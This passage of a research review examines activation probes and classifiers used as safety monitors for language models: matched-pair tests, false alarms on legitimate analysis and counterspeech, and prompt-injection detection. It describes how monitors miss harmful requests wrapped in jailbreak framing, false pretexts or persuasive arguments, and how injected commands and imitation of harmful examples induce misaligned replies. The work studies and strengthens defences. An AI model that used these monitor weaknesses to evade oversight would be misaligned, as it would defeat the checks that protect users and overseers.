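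Fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison because researchers can change a model's refusals while keeping the requests identical, so differences in wording can't explain the results. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* covers 138 further-trained versions of eight models. In the versions that had become more compliant, the original probe and threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the template token, compared with at most 3% at the instruction token. The more harmful requests a version answered, the less separation the template-token probe kept (rank correlation −0.87).

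Some of the loss came from general changes at the template token. A probe for whether a request was long or short also got worse there, though its performance followed refusal much less closely than the harm probe's did. In every version, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests, the harm probe still mostly scored harmful prompts above harmless ones at this token. So the token must carry something besides the plan to refuse, which could be a judgement of harm or just the topic.

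Karne also tested types of probe that Mishra and colleagues left out. One averaged the activations over the whole request and had a ratio of 5.7. Two attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, had ratios of 3.2. The gap in Gemma therefore remained when probes read more tokens, but no one has run the disagreement test on such probes.

Training reduced the gap in the separate classifiers. When Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, its detection rate for the answered indirect requests rose from 24% to 98%, but it also began flagging 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings cut those false alarms to 1.1% and lowered detection to 89%. The classifier still flagged 9% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 0.4%, because its training data included words like "kill" only in harmful requests.

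Karne's indirect versions don't always keep the speech act the same. The rewriting model could use euphemism, a hypothetical or a pretext, and the example of indirect wording asks how a character in a story might quietly take advantage of an elderly neighbour. Two people checked 100 sets of versions; one judged that 97 kept the same underlying request, and the other judged that all 100 did. Two automatic graders also both found harmful help in the answers to 297 of the 344 requests that got through only in softer wording. But asking for a scene is a different act from asking for a plan, so a probe that scores the story lower may be responding to that difference as well as to the milder words.

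## Same topic, different act: harmful requests against legitimate analysis

Karne's rewrites kept the request and changed its wording. Testing whether probes distinguish acts requires keeping the topic and most of the wording while changing what the user asks for. Schwarz ran the most direct test of this kind, in which probes separated AdvBench requests from XSTest questions almost perfectly.

### 450 matched pairs

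Each of Schwarz's matched pairs contains a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic. The legitimate one asks for something like analysis, content moderation, research, prevention or authorised security work. Schwarz withholds the harmful requests, but an invented pair in the same style might be:

- "Draft a step-by-step guide that new recruits to our gang can follow to alter birth dates in stolen passports before we sell them."
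- "Draft a step-by-step guide that new recruits to our border team can follow to spot altered birth dates in stolen passports before boarding."

Both are orders, both ask for a guide, and they share most of their words. Only the gang wants help with a crime.

Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand. For the main set, Qwen 2.5 32B wrote two candidate pairs for each of the 70 places, with 20 to 38 words per request. Schwarz accepted 132 of the 140 candidates without changes and used one for each place. Three further sets contain another 380 pairs.

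Schwarz counts a request as harmful if carrying it out would materially help someone do harm. Dangerous vocabulary alone doesn't make a request harmful, and neither does harmful material that the user wants analysed, translated or moderated. Authorisation counts only if the request mentions it. The labels therefore describe the act the user performs in the text, whatever the user privately intends.

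No second person checked the labels, but an AI judge agreed with 97% of the harmful labels and 91% of the harmless ones. Leaving out the pairs where it disagreed with Schwarz changed no AUROC by more than about 0.02. The judge also assessed how well the pairs were matched. It found the same topic in 93% of its assessments but the same form of request in only 72%, which means many pairs differ in how the user asks as well as in what the user asks for.

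### Thresholds that flag both requests

Schwarz applied the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca to the pairs without changing the probes or their thresholds. The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Small 24B, and the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen 2.5.

On the main 70 pairs, AUROC fell from 0.996–0.999 to 0.701–0.860. The monitors detected 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99% of the harmless partners. On the other three sets, they flagged 47 to 100% of the harmless requests. At the same thresholds, the monitors had flagged almost none of XSTest's harmless questions.

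That contrast counts against the simplest trigger-word explanation, but it fits probes that mainly track how dangerous the subject is. Such probes should flag the border team's request and not flag a question about killing a Python process, which is roughly how these probes behaved.

Prompt length may explain some of the false alarms. Because Schwarz's method keeps each coordinate's largest value, a longer prompt has more chances to score high. XSTest's prompts are mostly short questions, while every request in the main pairs has at least 20 words. Length can't easily explain why one request in a pair scores higher than the other, but it could push both over the threshold. On one set, the Mistral 7B monitor flagged all 120 harmful requests and 119 of the 120 harmless ones, which looks more like a general upward shift in scores than a response to each request individually.

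Two features of the experiment also limit what one can infer. First, Schwarz used versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the refusal direction removed. The removal probably didn't cause the false alarms, because the rates follow the model family. On the three further sets, the modified Qwen and the ordinary one flagged 47 to 77% of harmless requests, while the modified Llama and the two ordinary Mistral models flagged 96 to 100%. Second, and more importantly, the main test gave the models bare text without the chat template, so nothing marked the text as a user's message to an assistant, and there was no template token to read. A chat model might represent a request differently when it arrives in its usual format.

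The false alarms also depend on the type of probe. Schwarz fitted other classifiers to the same activations from the AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. The table compares one of them, logistic regression, with the original probes and two text-only baselines on the main pairs.

| Trained on AdvBench and Alpaca | AUROC | Harmful requests detected | Harmless partners flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
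| Logistic regression | 0.799–0.893 | 43–67% | 1–7% |
| Word counts | 0.535 | 73% | 66% |
| Character counts | 0.567 | 79% | 80% |

Logistic regression nearly eliminated the false alarms but missed a third to more than half of the harmful requests. It ranked the requests better than the difference of means did, but not well enough for the old threshold to work.

The text-only baselines did little better than guessing. AdvBench's vocabulary is evidently a poor guide to which request in a pair is harmful, so the probes' advantage must come from something else in the activations.

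### Why good ordering does not give a threshold

Within the main pairs, the difference-of-means probes did fairly well. The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83 to 93% of them, compared with 59% for word counts. It may seem odd that a probe can order pairs so reliably and still be a poor monitor. Two pairs are enough to show how this happens:

| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless partner |
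|---|---|---|
| Passports | 5 | 4 |
| Parking permits | 3 | 2 |

The harmful request scores higher in both pairs. But AUROC compares every harmful request with every harmless one, and the harmful permit request (3) scores below the harmless passport request (4). Three of the four comparisons are correct, so the AUROC is 0.75. No threshold classifies all four requests correctly. A threshold of 2.5 catches both harmful requests but also flags the harmless passport request, and a threshold of 4.5 raises no false alarms but misses the harmful permit request.

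We can write the scores in a pair as

$$s_{\text{harmless}} = t, \qquad s_{\text{harmful}} = t + a$$

where $t$ comes from what the two requests share, such as their topic, and $a$ is the difference made by what the user asks for. The probe orders a pair correctly whenever $a$ is positive. For one threshold to work across all pairs, $a$ must exceed the whole range of $t$. In the example, $a$ is 1 and $t$ ranges from 2 to 4, so the threshold would need an $a$ of more than 2. A monitor in service receives one prompt without its partner, so it has no way to subtract $t$.

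Schwarz measured how much the shared part matters by comparing each harmful request with the harmless request from another pair in the same category of harm.

| Model | Harmful request scores above its own partner | Above a partner from another pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 86% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 93% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93% | 88% |

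Accuracy fell in every model, although the drop for Qwen 2.5 32B was small and might be chance. So even within a category of harm, the score depends partly on a request's specific topic and phrasing.

The model itself can often tell the requests apart. Schwarz showed Qwen 2.5 32B the two requests from 151 pairs, in both orders, and asked which would be more harmful if someone carried it out. It chose correctly 98% of the time. The probe ordered 87% of the same pairs correctly, with an AUROC of 0.824. Being asked to compare two requests may cause the model to work out something that it doesn't work out when it reads only one, so the gap doesn't prove that a better probe could have found the answer in the activations. Sadhu and colleagues found a similar gap when a model could reason before judging compliance.

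### Recovering the distinction

For each of three models, Schwarz trained classifiers on four-fifths of the main matched pairs and tested them on the rest. Their AUROCs were 0.980 to 0.995. With thresholds chosen on the training pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 4 to 11%. Classifiers trained on the main pairs also ranked requests from the two largest additional sets well, with AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982.

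So the activations do contain something that separates these requests. The direction from AdvBench and Alpaca simply isn't a good way to read it.

A second remedy needs no labels from the pairs. Schwarz assembled a broader reference set of 4,082 requests in 43 categories and computed a whitened difference of means from part of it:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within the harmful and harmless classes. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot regardless of whether the prompt is harmful. If the coordinates vary independently, each coordinate's weight is its difference in means divided by its variance.

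The passport and permit scores show why this can help. Suppose each activation has two coordinates, one for topic and one for what the user asks for. The harmful and harmless passport requests are at (4, 1) and (4, 0), and the harmful and harmless permit requests are at (2, 1) and (2, 0). If the reference classes differ by 1 on average in both coordinates, the ordinary difference of means adds the coordinates, which gives the scores in the earlier table. If the reference requests also have a variance of 4 in topic and 0.25 in the other coordinate, the whitened weights are 0.25 and 4. The harmful requests then score 5 and 4.5, the harmless ones score 1 and 0.5, and any threshold between 1 and 4.5 separates them.

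On the main pairs, whitening gave AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 and ordered every pair correctly in all three models. Schwarz set thresholds at the fifth percentile of harmful scores in a held-out part of the reference set. These thresholds detected 94 to 97% of the harmful requests in the main pairs and flagged 16 to 26% of the harmless ones. On the largest set, with 217 pairs, they detected 81 to 85% and flagged 5 to 7%.

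This is a large improvement on flagging 69% or more, although it would still inconvenience up to a quarter of the legitimate users in the main set. It is hard to say how much whitening contributed, because Schwarz also changed the training data, used the chat template, and averaged activations over the request instead of keeping the largest values. Schwarz selected this method after seeing that it ranked the pairs well, so the results may overstate how well it works.

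One of the less successful methods came closest to testing force and content directly. It checked whether the start of the prompt activated both a pattern for the form of a request and a pattern for harmful content. Its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. That makes sense because, in Schwarz's pairs, the border team and the gang both make requests and both mention forged passports, so a detector that only checks for both patterns should score them alike. To tell them apart, it would have to represent that the user is requesting the forgery.

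### How far the words alone get

Activation scores reached an AUROC above 0.98 on matched pairs, but this does not show that the models represent the requested act, because a classifier trained on the same labels using only word counts reached about 0.95. When Schwarz added activation scores to a text-based score, the AUROC changed by −0.005 to −0.002, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The two requests in a pair must differ in wording, and some of those differences recur across pairs. Requests for legitimate analysis often use verbs such as "classify", "review" or "spot", and a model that writes hundreds of these requests will probably reuse the same few. A probe can learn to detect those verbs without detecting who wants what done. It may still be reading a representation of the act, but these pairs can't establish that.

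An earlier version of Schwarz's study, which used a previous collection of pairs, included a harder test on pairs generated in a different batch. Classifiers trained on activations had AUROCs of 0.888 to 0.929 on held-out pairs, but only 0.661 to 0.780 on the other batch. The AUROCs of classifiers using word and character counts fell further, from about 0.85 to between 0.557 and 0.603. So the activations added some information that was still useful on the other batch, but much of the original success came from regularities in how one batch was written.

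Those classifiers also failed on XSTest, flagging 80 to 100% of its harmless questions at thresholds that caught 95% of harmful requests in the pairs. This may be because nearly all the harmless requests they were trained on asked for analysis or prevention. "How do I kill a Python process?" asks for neither, so it may have looked more like the harmful requests. The revised study replaced the main pairs and found much better transfer between sets, so the newer classifiers may not have this problem. The original probes passed XSTest but failed on matched pairs, and the classifiers trained on the earlier pairs did the opposite, which is a good reason to test any monitor on both.

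### Pairs that differ by a few words

Wu and Wei built half a million pairs in which the two requests share most of their words, so such shortcuts are less likely to work. They also tested only base models, so a learned plan to refuse is unlikely to explain their results.

They found that a probe's error, 1 minus AUROC, depends on model size and the number of labels in a regular way. For a model with $N$ billion parameters and a probe trained on $D$ labels, the error is approximately

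$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

$E(N)$ is the error that remains with unlimited labels. With few labels, the fraction is close to 1 and the error is close to 0.5, the same as guessing. With more labels, the fraction shrinks and the error approaches $E(N)$.

Wu and Wei give the constants $A$ = 0.15, $\alpha$ = 0.22 and $B$ = 3,400 for a probe that reads every layer and token of Qwen 2.5 to judge whether statements are true. For the 7.6-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.56 with 200 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with a million. The same kind of formula, with different constants, fits their data on harmful requests.

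Schwarz's classifiers needed only 112 labelled requests to exceed 0.98. The comparison with Wu and Wei's probe is loose, since truth and harm are different tasks and their probe has many more weights to fit. Even so, both the small number of examples needed and the word-count result suggest that the differences in Schwarz's pairs are easy to find.

Wu and Wei's pairs have a different limitation for our question. In the pair about twenty-pound notes and stage money, both users want help printing something. The pair changes what is requested, but both messages are still requests, so a probe could succeed by learning which objects are dangerous to make. That probe could still flag a museum curator who asks how to recognise forged banknotes.

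Another of their datasets comes closer to the moderator's question. In each example, the user provides some content and a policy clause, and asks whether the content violates the clause. The examples come in pairs with the same content but different clauses, only one of which the content violates. A probe trained on these labels should score violations high. But the user is asking for a verdict in both examples, so if an operator used that score to screen users' requests, the monitor would flag moderators whenever they asked about content that did violate the clause. Good performance on this dataset would show that activations encode how content relates to a rule, which is useful for moderation, but it would not show whether they separate the content from the user's own request.

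Wu and Wei report AUROC but not false-alarm rates. As the passport and permit example showed, there may be no usable threshold even when AUROC is respectable.

### What hard negatives fix

Hard negatives are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, such as the legitimate requests in matched pairs. Adding them to the training data keeps a probe from relying on a superficial cue only if the added examples contain that cue. Mishra and colleagues found that their probes learned not to flag alarming words but then flagged jailbreak-style framing.

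Detecting prompt injections poses a closely related problem. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an AI agent reads during a task. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes on six open models to detect these instructions. The usual training data takes its harmless examples from other points in the attacked conversations. On the corresponding test, a baseline that used only position in the conversation and text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, so a probe could do well without detecting the injection.

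Kale and Vishwanath therefore added two kinds of hard negative. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injected text. A "look-alike" keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. The table shows how often probes flagged each kind in applications they had trained on.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
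| Standard plus clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Standard plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Standard plus both | 16% | 9% |

Adding clean twins to the training data did little to reduce the probe's false alarms on look-alikes, and adding look-alikes only partly reduced its false alarms on clean twins. Each addition mainly trained the probe to ignore the feature that the added examples shared with the attacks.

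Their most relevant test for speech acts used harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. These have the same grammatical mood as an injected order but a different addressee. Standard probes flagged 90% of them. Probes trained with the full set of additions flagged 33%, although their training data contained no such instructions. This improvement suggests that the probes had learned something more general than the two templates.

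In applications the new probes had never encountered, false alarms stayed low, at 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes. But at the default threshold, the new probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probes. The same additions also helped a filter that reads only the text, so their success is not evidence about activations in particular.

Hard negatives from one source may not resemble those that real users write. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests text-based injection detectors, reports that hard-negative training removed false alarms on curated, template-like prompts but left most of those on prompts from outside sources. Increasing the number of hard negatives from 100 to 419 didn't solve the problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* similarly reports that harm probes clearly beat a text-only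 baseline on prompts written to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set.

A good dataset for our question would therefore need many kinds of legitimate requests, written by many people, with all requests from some sources held out for testing. It would also need harmful requests that use analytical language. Otherwise the probe could learn to treat phrases like "for moderation purposes" as evidence that a request is harmless.

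### What the prompt leaves out

Better pairs cannot add information that is missing from the prompt. Suppose 1,000 people send the same message, "Check this login page for weaknesses and tell me how to get in." 900 of them own the page or have permission to test it, and the other 100 are trying to break into somebody else's account. A monitor that has only the message must treat all 1,000 people the same way, so it either raises 900 false alarms or misses 100 intruders.

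More generally, if a fraction $\eta(x)$ of the people who send prompt $x$ would misuse the answer, then any monitor that reads only the prompt makes errors on at least

$$\min\big(\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x)\big)$$

of those occasions. Here the minimum is 0.1. Using a larger model or more labels doesn't lower it. Schwarz's labelling rule avoids the problem by judging only what the request says, which is sensible for a test of representations, but it means that even a perfect score on the pairs would not settle who deserves help.

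Users can add the missing context to the prompt, but that context may be false. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, a user asked about methods of creating fraudulent invoices and presented the request as "effective fraud prevention". Gemma 3 12B began to explain common techniques, and neither the probes shown for that example nor Llama Guard 3 flagged the request.

Of 750 harmful requests made with persuasive arguments, Llama 3 8B answered 366 that Latent Guard (at both tokens) and Llama Guard 3 also missed. The counts were 411 for Gemma 3 12B and 568 for Qwen3 8B. They rely on the same crude method of recognising refusals, so some of the answers may have given little help.

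When harmful and harmless requests had the same kind of jailbreak-style wrapping, Latent Guard did little better than random flagging at its published threshold. Mishra and colleagues added the share of harmful requests it passed to the share of harmless requests it flagged. Random flagging would total 1, and Latent Guard's total was between 0.78 and 0.96 in every model. Llama Guard 3 had a total of 0.50 on the same text, so missing context can't account for all of Latent Guard's errors.

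How much missing context matters also depends on the act. If a forger asks only for a verdict on a pasted message, the monitor can safely pass the request without knowing who he is. If he asks how people fabricate invoices, the answer may be as useful to a fraudster as to an auditor. For requests like the second, Schwarz suggests relying on evidence from outside the prompt, such as a verified role, proof of ownership or human review. Those checks should still run when the probe score is low, and a high score alone shouldn't overrule them.

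## Asserting, quoting and reporting harmful words

In Schwarz's matched pairs, the user makes both requests, but the harmful words in the moderator's message are someone else's. The problem of handling other people's words arose in content filters before researchers trained probes for harm. Most of the evidence on it concerns behaviour, meaning the labels and answers that classifiers and language models give. Only the work on prompt injections examines activations, which researchers have used to try to detect commands hidden in the text that an agent reads.

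### Filters that flag counterspeech

Somebody who argues against a false or hateful post usually has to repeat some of it. For example, "The claim that this vaccine is gene therapy is wrong" contains the claim it rejects. Researchers call such replies counterspeech. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could tell these replies from the posts they answer, using 1,826 pairs of a harmful post and a reply. The longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

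The models decided whether a text used harmful language or only mentioned it. In a separate task, they did ordinary moderation, deciding whether a text was hate speech or misinformation. The table gives their errors on counterspeech.

| Error on counterspeech | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Took a mention of hate speech for use | 6.8% | 20.0% |
| Flagged the reply as hate speech | 11.1% | 8.9% |
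| Took a mention of misinformation for use | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| Flagged the reply as misinformation | 22.1% | 10.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo appears better at recognising mentions only because it used that label so often, including for half of the posts that actually spread misinformation. Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity filter, flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech.

The errors on the two tasks tended to occur on the same replies. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the counterspeech it had mistaken for use and 4.5% of the rest. This fits the idea that confusing use with mention causes false alarms, although some replies may be hard to classify in both tasks.

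GPT-4 flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that didn't. Few replies contained them, and Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people tend to quote verbatim when the language is more severe, so the marks themselves may not be the cause. GPT-4 was less likely to flag replies with words like "fake" and "lies", while the word most typical of the replies it wrongly flagged was "please". It seems to have recognised forceful denunciations more easily than polite corrections.

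Gligorić and colleagues then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction in the prompt:

| Added to the prompt | Replies flagged as hate | Hate speech detected | Replies flagged as misinformation | Misinformation detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| An explanation of use and mention | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Worked examples | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
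| Both, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The full treatment removed most of the false alarms on hate speech and more than half of those on misinformation, but GPT-4 missed slightly more of the harmful posts.

### Better judgement or a higher bar

A fall in false alarms can mean that a model has become better at telling harmless texts from harmful ones, or only that it has become less willing to flag anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. If $H$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

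$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a higher $c$ means a higher threshold for flagging or refusing.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these measures to refusals by 13 models. A system prompt is the standing instruction an operator gives a model before the user's message. They wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly, or treating harmful text as data to classify or transform. They used the same user requests, from HarmBench and XSTest, with every system prompt.

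System prompts changed the models' threshold for refusing much more than their discrimination. The threshold averaged 0.30 when the prompt stressed refusal and 0.55 when it stressed answering, and every model shifted in the same direction. Discrimination, averaged across families, ranged only from 2.25 to 2.46. More explicit instructions lowered the threshold from 0.51 to 0.36 but barely changed discrimination.

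Suppose a model has a $d'$ of 2.4. Lowering $c$ from 0.55 to 0.30 raises its refusals of unsafe requests, such as the forger's, from 74% to 82%, but it also raises its refusals of safe ones, such as the moderator's, from 4% to 7%.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's measure treats all replies other than refusals alike, so it would show no gain if a model learned to ask a clarifying question instead of answering. A small Llama model labelled the replies, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of a sample. The three newest models answered only 28 to 30 requests each. More fundamentally, XSTest never asks a model to judge a quoted message, so there was little in it to which an instruction to treat harmful text as data could apply.

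Gligorić and colleagues' counterspeech did contain such mentions, and their results are more encouraging. Before any teaching, GPT-4's $d'$, calculated from their figures, is about 2.2 for hate speech and 2.7 for misinformation. With the explanation, the examples and step-by-step reasoning, it rises to 2.9 and 3.0. The explanation alone raises it to 2.4 for hate speech but leaves it at 2.7 for misinformation, where it mainly made GPT-4 more reluctant to flag. So an instruction that defines mention may only make a model more reluctant to flag, and the model may have to reason about the particular text to judge it better.

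### Counterspeech after 2024

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) evaluated three other models that, like GPT-4, are now old. It used HateCheck, a collection of short texts that each test one feature of hate speech or of harmless speech that resembles it. For all three models, the most common error was flagging counterspeech that quotes hate.

| Harmless text | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
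|---|---|---|---|
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | 80% | 42% | 69% |

Offensive vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 got only 6% of harmless texts with swear words wrong.

Stronger models may have solved the easy cases. For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) built 163 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 of the pairs, both sentences contain the same slur against a woman, and only one condemns it. A frontier language model labelled every pair correctly. The best of five simple text classifiers labelled 93% of these slur sentences correctly but got both sentences right in only 82% of pairs. It missed some misogynistic sentences but never flagged counterspeech.

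The perfect score should be read with some caution. Yadav and Bhardwaj call the frontier model an "author-model ceiling" and provide a separate procedure for testing outside models. The sentences also come from 40 templates, so a model needs to recognise only a limited range of constructions.

The labels are also a problem, because the running example of "use" is actually a report of an insult. It translates as "She was called [slur]", while the example of counterspeech translates as "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong". Both sentences mention the slur, and they differ in whether the speaker calls the insult wrong. A classifier that learned these labels could allow the campaigner's sentence but flag a reporter's, or that of a victim describing what happened to her.

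Yadav and Bhardwaj also found a shortcut in an earlier collection of 500 comments. Its makers had replaced offensive words with placeholders, and a rule that flagged every comment containing a placeholder classified all 500 correctly. A probe trained on such data could reach a perfect AUROC just by detecting the placeholders.

A system that rarely flags harmless texts may still miss reports of harm. *SITO* (2026) reports that a commercial text-safety service flagged only 1.3% of deliberately difficult harmless texts in English, and none of the educational ones. The rate on original Ukrainian texts was 4.3%, and all the false alarms there were on texts that differed from a harmful text by a minimal edit. The service caught 95% of messages from perpetrators but only 64% of third-party reports of ongoing harm.

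Someone who writes that a neighbour is beating his child is not threatening anyone, so a monitor for harmful requests should pass the message, but a child-protection service needs to see it. The right score for a report therefore depends on what the operator wants to find. The monitoring service lets customers declare a setting, such as an abuse-reporting channel. In an exploratory run on helpline conversations, declaring the setting removed flags, including some on third-party reports, and caught no additional cases.

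### How models treat reported claims

Models respond differently to a fact than to a report that somebody stated it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) gave models new information about an ordinary claim and measured how far their probability for the claim moved. When the information began with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned", the probability moved 2.0 to 5.4 points less in the expected direction for six of seven model configurations. The effect on the seventh was too small to establish.

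Treating the speaker as somewhat unreliable would explain why models moved less, but not why some moved the wrong way more often, with one going from 16% of cases to 22%. The models' answers depend on who asserts the claim, and *Hearsay or Fact?* suggests two possible reasons. "Someone said" may sound like a hint that the speaker doubts the claim, or it may lead a model to reason about the conversation instead of the claim.

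Zheng and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in work on Moore's paradox. They compared the models' judgements with several imaginary speakers, and most matched a speaker who may assert only what she believes, except when she reads aloud, teases or misspeaks.

Automatic judges can still attribute a claim to the wrong speaker. When several AI agents work together, one may correctly report another's mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found that an automatic judge detected the conflict with the facts in such reports but counted it as the reporting agent's own false claim. A harm monitor would make the same mistake if it flagged the moderator for the forger's request.

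### Harmful text inside a harmless task

Treating every quotation as safe has its own risks, because quoting dangerous instructions still passes them on. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined how nine language models handle harmful text supplied by users. They assembled 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories and attached them to nine everyday tasks that are harmless in themselves, including translating, polishing, summarising and story writing.

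In the translation task, 51% of the texts led to a harmful reply, averaged across the models. Qwen3 gave harmful replies on an average of about four of the nine tasks per text, compared with about 0.2 for Llama 3. Models gave harmful replies more often when the task relied mainly on the supplied text than when it relied on their own knowledge. Telling a model to check the material for safety substantially reduced harmful replies. Separate filters were less reliable when the harmful passage was part of a longer document.

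These models evidently judged the task more than the text, a weakness they share with any probe that detects only the user's speech act.

But a harmful reply here doesn't always mean the model made a bad decision. Chu and colleagues used a moderation model to judge whether the reply contained harmful content, and an accurate translation of hateful or violent writing will contain it. They compare the models with professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to turn down material that could harm the public. But a court translator has to translate a threat that is part of the evidence. Graphic violence was among the categories most likely to produce harmful replies, and translating a description of violence doesn't give anyone a method for committing it. The 51% therefore includes both replies that pass on something dangerous and replies that a moderator or a lawyer might legitimately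 need.

### The same answers as examples and as documents

The evidence so far comes from comparing different texts or different tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, came closer to isolating mention by keeping harmful answers fixed and changing how the model received them. They studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow examples of bad behaviour make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For instance, reckless financial tips may lead it to give reckless advice about loneliness.

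Each prompt contained eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. One version presented them as the assistant's past answers, followed by an empty slot for its next answer. The other presented the same text as documents to consult. The model then received one of 64 questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned replies 30 percentage points more often for finance and 32 points more often for sports when the advice appeared as past answers. The rate stayed below 1% when the advice appeared as documents.

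The misaligned replies disappeared when Liu and colleagues kept the question-and-answer layout but labelled the answers as bad examples or as other people's cases, so the layout alone wasn't enough to cause them. They then presented harmful and safe advice as documents of matched length, with and without an instruction to continue in the same style. The table shows the share of misaligned replies to 35 questions unrelated to money, danger or health.

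| Advice in the documents | Told to continue its style? | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | no | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe | no | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe | yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For finance, the instruction to continue adds 54.3 points when the advice is harmful and nothing when it is safe. The corresponding difference for sports is 52.9 points. The increase requires both the harmful words and the instruction to continue.

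In the top row, the documents mention reckless advice that somebody gave. In the row below, the same words in the same documents serve as a pattern for the model's own answers. An instruction elsewhere in the prompt can therefore change whether the model treats words as its own, even when their format stays the same. To predict the misaligned replies, a probe would need to detect harmful content combined with an invitation to continue it. If it detected only the content, it would score these two rows alike, and if it detected only the invitation, it would score the harmful and safe versions alike.

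Liu and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for the result. The model may just be following an instruction to imitate reckless advice, which wouldn't require a special internal marker for mention. They also analysed the model's internal representations, but their attempt to confirm a cause by steering activations gave a negative result, so the main evidence is behavioural.

Models also differ in how much the source of harmful words affects them. Gemini followed harmful answers about equally whether they appeared as its own past replies or as tool output. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies in 35% of finance cases when the answers appeared as its own, but in under 2% when they came from a tool. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between examples and documents.

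When a user message told the model to continue the harmful pattern, 40 to 56% of replies were misaligned. A system message that described the block as untrusted evidence cut this to zero in all four tests, with 105 replies in each. The model could still use facts that appeared only inside the block, so a general reluctance to answer probably doesn't explain the drop. Gupta and Tanwisuth's broad priorities were less specific about which words to treat as evidence, which may be why they changed discrimination so little.

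### Commands that an agent should only read

Resisting prompt injection requires the same distinction. Reynolds pairs two prompts that both contain a command to output the word "BLUE". In one, the command appears on a webpage that the user wants summarised, and in the other, the user gives it directly. A model has to work out whose command it is and whether that person has the authority to give it. It has to do the same for the request pasted into the moderator's prompt.

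An injection monitor should flag a command that an attacker has hidden in a webpage, because the agent might obey it. A monitor for harmful requests, however, should usually not flag a moderator's message that quotes a forger's request. Both monitors need to attribute the words to their speaker, so a monitor that only detects commands will fail at both tasks.

Kale and Vishwanath trained their probes on activations at the last formatting token before the agent's reply. Adding clean twins of the attacks, which lack the injected text, and harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced false alarms on both. It also improved the ranking of attacks above their clean twins, raising AUROC from 0.87 to 0.98 in familiar applications, although a better classifier accounted for nearly half of that gain.

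Harmless instructions to a human reader give the best view of whether these probes track who should act. With the same classifier throughout, each addition reduced false alarms on them:

| Training data | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|
| Standard | 85% |
| Standard plus clean twins | 50% |
| Standard plus look-alikes | 42% |
| Standard plus both | 26% |

With both additions, the probe still flagged a quarter of these instructions. The improvement also depended on formatting. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack templates that had appeared in training only with real attacks. In familiar applications, the improved probes flagged 49% of these notices, compared with 11% in the template they had trained on. The probes had partly learned to flag certain templates regardless of their content.

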